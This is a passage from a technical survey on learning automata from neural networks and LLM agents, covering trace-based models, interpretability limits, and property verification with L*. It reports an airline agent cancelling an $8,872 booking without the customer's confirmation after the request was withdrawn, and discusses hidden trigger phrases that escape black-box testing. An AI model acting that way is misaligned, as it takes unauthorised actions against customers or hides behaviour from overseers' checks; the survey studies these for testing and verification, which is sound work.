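ATLAS and the method of Cho and colleagues, unlike L*, learn from recorded traces, which contain no information about situations that didn't arise. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that observed behaviour alone cannot identify the machine that generated it. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their automaton as a model of the traces.

*ProbGuard* (2025) also learns from runs of the agent instead of chosen prefixes. It derives a list of yes-or-no conditions from a safety rule, treats each combination of answers as a state, and samples runs, aiming to estimate every transition probability accurately. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits Markov chains to agents' traces to estimate their reliability, checks how well the chains fit, and reports uncertainty intervals.

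*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to learning by queries. Its program sends messages to a customer-service agent through the agent's chat window and can start a new conversation at any time. It holds 12 conversations of up to six turns, or 16 of up to ten for a banking agent, and steers the later ones towards behaviour that has rarely appeared. A language model labels each reply with an activity, and the program draws an edge wherever one activity directly followed another. The graphs averaged 30 to 43 activities for three of the agents and 96 for the banking agent.

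The program then uses the graph to choose tests. It leads the agent to one of the activities and does something unexpected at that point. In the example conversations with an airline agent, the agent cancelled a booking only after the customer had confirmed, so a graph of those conversations has no path that skips the confirmation. In a later test, a customer asked to cancel an $8,872 booking and withdrew the request in the next message, but the agent cancelled it immediately without asking for confirmation.

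For each agent, at most 50 tests covered between 39 and 46 distinct rules. Tests based on the same traces but without the graph covered 0.6 to 9.6 fewer rules, though the smaller differences may be due to chance. The counts varied between repetitions even though Lin and colleagues ran all models at their least random setting. Judging results with a language model was also error-prone. A manual check upheld the finding in 86 of the 150 test runs where an automatic auditor with access to the source code had confirmed a fault.

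A full round of these tests took 1,100 to 2,100 model calls and 7 to 76 million tokens. The airline agent used about 7,300 tokens per call. At this rate, the 2.5 million queries for a ten-state table over the full vocabulary would use 18 billion tokens.

A conversational agent that can be reset responds to a chosen series of messages, which is a kind of membership query, although Lin and colleagues say that conversational agents answer neither membership nor equivalence queries. No trained network answers equivalence queries. The main difficulty with agents is that the messages are free text, the replies vary, and the labels depend on another language model's judgement.

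### The agent, its environment and the language model

An automaton built from an agent's traces describes the whole system, including the tools, the task and the instructions around the language model. The agent discovers a weakness on the machine with the misconfigured administrator rights, but the same agent would produce a different Markov chain on a properly configured machine, where that weakness is absent.

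Cho and colleagues compared four language models on the same customer-service tasks. A single automaton built from the traces of all four could replay every model's traces perfectly. This is weak evidence that the models behave alike, because a combined automaton would accept all four models' behaviour even if they differed. Separate automata built for each model are better evidence, and these shared 80% to 92% of their transitions. Classifiers trained to predict one model's failures also worked on the others, though less well, with an average score of 0.786 instead of 0.877. Cho and colleagues conclude that the surrounding system shapes the structure more than the language model does.

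One would isolate the agent's own decisions by treating the results of its actions as inputs and the actions as outputs. The automaton would then describe what the agent does after each result, but not how likely the result was. Learning it properly requires enough control over the environment to present results that would rarely occur naturally. The automaton would still describe the language model together with its instructions and tools, so changing the instructions may change the automaton.

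### Language models as teachers

*L*LM* combines automata learning with a large language model, but it learns the rules of a task rather than the behaviour of the language model. In its main example, a robot on a grid must avoid lava, reach a charging station and, if it gets wet, dry off before charging. The language model receives a description of the task and answers questions about whether particular routes are acceptable. Examples of successful routes supply what the description leaves out, and labelled examples take precedence over the model's answers.

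The model may also answer "unsure", because in early experiments it often expressed uncertainty in its reasoning but made up an answer anyway. When asked to write out the whole DFA, it produced structures that had little to do with the task.

If the language model wrongly says that a wet robot may charge, an automaton extracted to describe the model faithfully should reproduce this mistake. In *L*LM*, the same automaton would be wrong, and the example routes are meant to correct it. Similarly, in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a language model proposes DFAs to speed up learning in another system, and the algorithm can discard them as it runs.

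## What an automaton built from behaviour can explain and verify

People extract automata to understand a model or to check that it obeys a rule. Checking requires less accuracy, because an automaton can reveal a real fault in the model even when it describes the model poorly.

### From a readable automaton to an understood model

The argument that extraction makes a model understandable has three premises:

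1. The extracted automaton agrees with the model.
2. A person can read the automaton.
3. A person who can read an automaton that agrees with the model understands the model.

Researchers can usually show that an automaton agrees with the model only on a sample of strings, so the automaton describes how the model treats strings like those. The two-state Parity automaton works for strings of any length, but it was extracted from transformers that failed to track parity after about 17 symbols.

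Many extracted automata are also too large to read. The PDFA for English verbs had 4,999 states and 33 symbols, or about 165,000 transitions. A smaller automaton is easier to read but may agree less well with the model, so meeting one of the first two premises often makes the other harder to meet.

Even in a small automaton, the states don't come with descriptions of what they mean. In the DFA for (01)*, state B is easy to describe as "a 0 has just been read and a 1 must come next", because the language is already familiar. With an unfamiliar model, the reader has to work out such descriptions. L* helps a little, because it provides a string that leads to each state and suffixes that distinguish the states.

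The third premise fails even if the automaton is tiny and agrees with the model on every string, because different computations can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model has to track the order of three objects that start in the order ABC. The symbol a swaps the first two objects, and b swaps the last two. The table shows three ways to find the order after abab.

| Method | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
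| One swap at a time | ABC, BAC, BCA, CBA, CAB | CAB |
| Combining neighbours | ab moves the first object to the end, so abab does this twice | CAB |
| Odd or even first | four swaps is an even number, which leaves ABC, BCA and CAB, and a second computation picks one | CAB |

All three methods give the right order for every sequence of swaps, so L* would extract the same six-state Moore machine from each.

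Real transformers trained on the same task can use different methods. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers on reordering tasks of this kind. Some models combined neighbouring groups of moves, doubling the length of the groups at each layer. Others first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even, then combined groups to find the rest of the answer. The researchers found no sign of models that applied one move at a time, as an automaton does. The method a model learned varied randomly between training runs. Li and colleagues told the methods apart mainly by overwriting internal activations and training small classifiers to read information from them.

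The difference in method can matter in practice, since the models that first computed parity (odd or even) were sometimes much less reliable on long sequences. Two models can therefore yield the same automaton when a learner tests them on short strings but behave differently on longer ones. Someone who knew the mechanism would have reason to expect this, but could not predict it from the automaton alone.

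An accurate automaton shows which differences between prefixes affect a model's later outputs and which do not. Any mechanism that produces the model's behaviour must preserve the differences that affect later outputs. The automaton therefore describes what the model computes, but does not identify the mechanism it uses.

### What activations add

Adriaensen and Maene consider the 2018 method's partition of the network's internal vectors a key strength, because it ties the automaton's states to regions of the network's state space. A reader can then find the region that corresponds to a given state, which isn't possible with an automaton built only from outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, treats automata built from an RNN's hidden states as an early way to model a network's mechanism. Most researchers now prefer to look for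 circuits, which are parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour.

The link between states and regions is weaker in a transformer than in an RNN, because no later position uses the activations that Adriaensen and Maene partition. Overwriting them after one symbol would not change how the transformer processes the next, while overwriting an RNN's hidden vector can change every later output. The regions show where the state is expressed in the transformer, but the information may be stored elsewhere.

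Full access to a network doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and many reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They also tested two algorithms for XOR by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm and making the matching change in the neurons. Both passed perfectly, each in several places in the network.

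Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. One alternative is to accept any explanation that helps people predict or control the model. By that standard, an output-only automaton is a good explanation to the extent that it predicts the model's behaviour on new strings. It is less useful for control, since it doesn't show which weights to change.

Researchers can extract an automaton from a model's outputs even when its owner keeps the weights secret, provided the interface returns suitable outputs. They can also use these automata to compare models with different architectures. An RNN's hidden vectors and a transformer's activations have no common coordinates, but an efficient algorithm can compare any two DFAs and, if they differ, find a shortest string on which they do. Researchers can then run both models on that string to see whether they differ too.

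A learner can also extract the difference between two models directly. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained one RNN on a Tomita language and another on part of the same language. Neither network appeared to accept anything outside the full language. The researchers then ran L* on the set of strings that the two networks classified differently. The resulting DFA accepted some strings, so the networks were not equivalent, and a closer look showed the second network rejected the empty string.

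### Why a proof about the automaton is not a proof about the model

To check whether an extracted DFA satisfies a rule, one writes a second DFA that accepts the forbidden strings and runs the two in parallel. Each step leads to a pair of states, one from each DFA. If both states in some reachable pair are accepting, the path to that pair spells a forbidden string that the extracted DFA accepts. If no reachable pair is like this, the extracted DFA satisfies the rule on strings of every length. With 100 states in one DFA and five in the other, there are at most 500 pairs to check.

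This is a complete proof about the automaton, but it can mislead about the model in two ways. Suppose a network has learned (01)*, and the rule to check is that it must never accept a string with two 1s in a row. The first hypothesis in the earlier run of L* wrongly accepted 11, so the check raises a false alarm, since the network rejects 11. The check can also miss a violation. If L* has found the correct three-state DFA for (01)*, but the network also wrongly accepts one string of 60 symbols that contains 11, the DFA passes the check even though the network breaks the rule.

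A false alarm is easy to detect by running the network on the string, and L* can then use that string as a counterexample to improve the DFA. A missed violation is much harder to detect because the automaton doesn't indicate where to look. The automaton can support only a statistical conclusion. If it never breaks the rule and disagrees with the network on at most 1% of strings from some distribution, then the network breaks the rule on at most 1% of those strings, because the two disagree on every string where the network breaks it.

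False alarms can be frequent. Mayr, Yovine and Visca trained an RNN on action sequences from a car's cruise control and checked a rule about when braking may occur. Of the seven DFAs they managed to extract, five broke the rule. The network rejected every forbidden string that the checker produced from these DFAs. The researchers then generated two million more sequences for each of the five and found no violation by the network.

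Extracting a bad automaton can also expose real faults in a network. The DFA for the email network was almost useless as a description, but while building it, Weiss and colleagues found strings that the network misclassifies, such as 2hs.net and 5x.nem.

### Learning the violations directly

Mayr, Yovine and Visca avoid false alarms by applying L* to the set of violations instead of the whole network. The answer to a membership query is "yes" only if the network accepts the string and the rule forbids it. The rule can be anything a program can check on one string, including a context-free grammar or another network.

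If the resulting DFA accepts any string, the network has definitely broken the rule, because L* creates an accepting state only after a query has returned "yes". The DFA also describes what the violations have in common. If the DFA accepts nothing, Angluin's random tests put an upper bound on how common violations can be. The times below are averages over five runs, and the ranges come from different settings for these tests.

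| Network's task | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | brake only after accelerating, and only once each time | no violation found, in under a second |
| Online shop | no purchase with an empty cart | violated, first example after 1 to 4 seconds |
| Online shop | no two purchase clicks in a row | violated, first example after 37 to 81 seconds |
| File-system logs | flag any log with a message type that never occurs in normal logs | violated, first example after 1 to 6 seconds |
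| DNA sequences | recognise a short pattern called a TATA box | no violation found, in 5 seconds to 14 minutes |

In the online shop, the researchers had planted the forbidden sequences in the training data to see whether the method would find them. The network had scored 100% on its test set. The DFA for the empty-cart rule showed a pattern in the violations: the user opened a session, viewed the list of products and then bought without adding anything to the cart.

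The DFA showed that the log classifier could treat a log as normal even if one of the first two messages was of a forbidden type. Testing had not revealed this, as the classifier made no errors of the relevant kind on 33,600 logs. For the DNA network, checking the rule was feasible even though ordinary extraction, which tries to describe the whole network, ran out of time in every attempt.

A result of "no violation found" is weaker than it looks because it rests on random testing alone. As long as every query returns "no", L* proposes a one-state DFA that accepts nothing. Learning becomes useful only once there is a violation to describe. With the loosest settings, the verdict on the cruise control rested on about 670 random strings, and a random test without L* would have been just as informative.

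### Using the rule to guide the search

*Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2021) reports detailed results for property-directed verification. This method keeps the network itself as the target but checks the rule on every hypothesis, however crude. The program waits until a hypothesis obeys the rule before testing at random whether the network accepts strings that the hypothesis rejects.

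They compared this with random testing alone and with extracting a complete DFA before checking it. They checked 138 rules in total on 30 RNNs trained on random regular languages, with a limit of ten minutes per check.

| Method | Average time | Violations found | Average length of violation | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 seconds | 122 | 111 symbols | 286,063 |
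| Extract, then check | 444 seconds | 30 | 7 symbols | 3,701,916 |
| Check every hypothesis | 21 seconds | 109 | 11 symbols | 28,318 |

Random testing found the most violations, but checking every hypothesis was over four times as fast and produced examples a tenth as long, which are far easier to diagnose. The final DFAs had 26 states on average, compared with 319 for complete extraction.

A short example can also reveal a whole family of errors. One network wrongly accepted abcee. In the DFA, abce formed a loop, which helped explain the error by suggesting that repeating abce would make no difference. The network's own answers confirmed this, as it wrongly accepted every string with 1 to 100 repetitions of abce followed by e. Khmelnitsky and colleagues automated this test and found such families for 81 of the 109 violations.

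In another experiment, seven RNNs had learned to recognise possible chains of contact between people, as in tracing an infection. Each person in a chain must have met the next at some time. The method found a violation of this rule in all seven networks within about a second, each time with a DFA of only two states. Such a small DFA explains almost nothing about how the network works, but the invalid chains contained only two people, so they directly identified pairs that the network had wrongly accepted as having met. Random testing was about as fast here, but the invalid chains it found were about 13 people long on average.

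Both groups tested only RNNs, but their methods need just accept-or-reject answers, so they would run unchanged on a transformer classifier. Carrasco and colleagues use a similar construction for language models. They combine GPT-2 with a guiding automaton during learning, but the automaton restricts what GPT-2 may write instead of checking it.

### Testing whether a model's text matches a known automaton

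Agarwal and colleagues propose to verify language models by first testing whether the model and a weighted automaton produce nearly the same distribution of texts. They measure the distance by summing the absolute difference between the two probabilities of each text. Half of this sum is the largest difference in the probability of any event. If the distance is 0.1 and the automaton never produces a forbidden text, the model produces one at most 5% of the time.

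For a chosen distance ε, their identity test has three steps:

1. Choose a cut-off length such that the automaton produces longer strings with a probability below ε/3.
2. Sample texts from the model, and reject the automaton if more than a fraction ε/3 of them exceed the cut-off.
3. Compare how often the shorter texts occur with the automaton's probabilities, using a standard test for distributions over a finite set.

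The test in the third step only separates distances below ε/3 from distances above ε. Once the longer strings are included, acceptance is evidence that the distance is at most about 5ε/3. Agarwal and colleagues say that, with high probability, the test accepts whenever the distance is below ε and rejects whenever it is above ε. No test based on a finite sample can do this, because it can't reliably tell distances just below ε from distances just above it.

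The formula for the cut-off is also wrong. If a one-state automaton stops with a probability of 1% after each symbol and ε = 0.3, the formula gives a cut-off of one symbol, but 98% of the automaton's strings are longer than that. The correct cut-off is 229 symbols. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 10⁶⁹ strings up to that length, and the number of samples required grows almost in proportion to the number of strings. The test is therefore realistic only for very short texts.

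### Behaviour that appears only on rare inputs

Suppose a company's customer-service model behaves well unless a message contains a particular phrase of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible phrases of that length. As in the password problem, an automaton extracted from this model would almost certainly be identical to one extracted from a model without the hidden behaviour, and it would pass every check that the harmless model passes.

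To avoid their lower bound on black-box queries, Agarwal and colleagues suggest restricting verification to sets of inputs with a compact description, such as a regular language. But a compact description of the inputs doesn't limit how the model behaves on them.

The planted sequences in the online shop don't contradict this. With the loosest settings, each round of testing used fewer than 1,000 random strings on average, so the forbidden behaviour can't have been very rare among them.

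Testing can rule out a rare trigger within a family small enough to search completely. If a tester suspects a three-word phrase drawn from a list of 100 words, there are a million candidates, and trying them all in one fixed message takes less than three hours at 100 queries per second. If none of them triggers the behaviour, the search has ruled them all out for that message, but one of them may still work in another message, or the trigger may use a word that is not on the list.

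Outside such a family, the evidence only limits how often the behaviour occurs. If a model passes N random tests, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such inputs is below about 3/N. A model that answers a million messages a day would have to pass about three million tests to show, with the same confidence, that it fails less than once a day. The tests would also have to resemble real messages. Most of the strings that L* submits don't, and a model that responds differently to unnatural inputs could pass all of them and still fail in use.

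Access to the weights makes another kind of guarantee possible. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) calculates bounds on an RNN's internal values to prove that no small change to a given input alters its classification, including changes that no tester would think of trying. The bounds become looser with each step of the sequence, so the method divides the range of possible values into smaller cases at the steps that matter most. The guarantee is about the network itself, but it only covers inputs close to the given one, which excludes a trigger phrase that looks nothing like that input.
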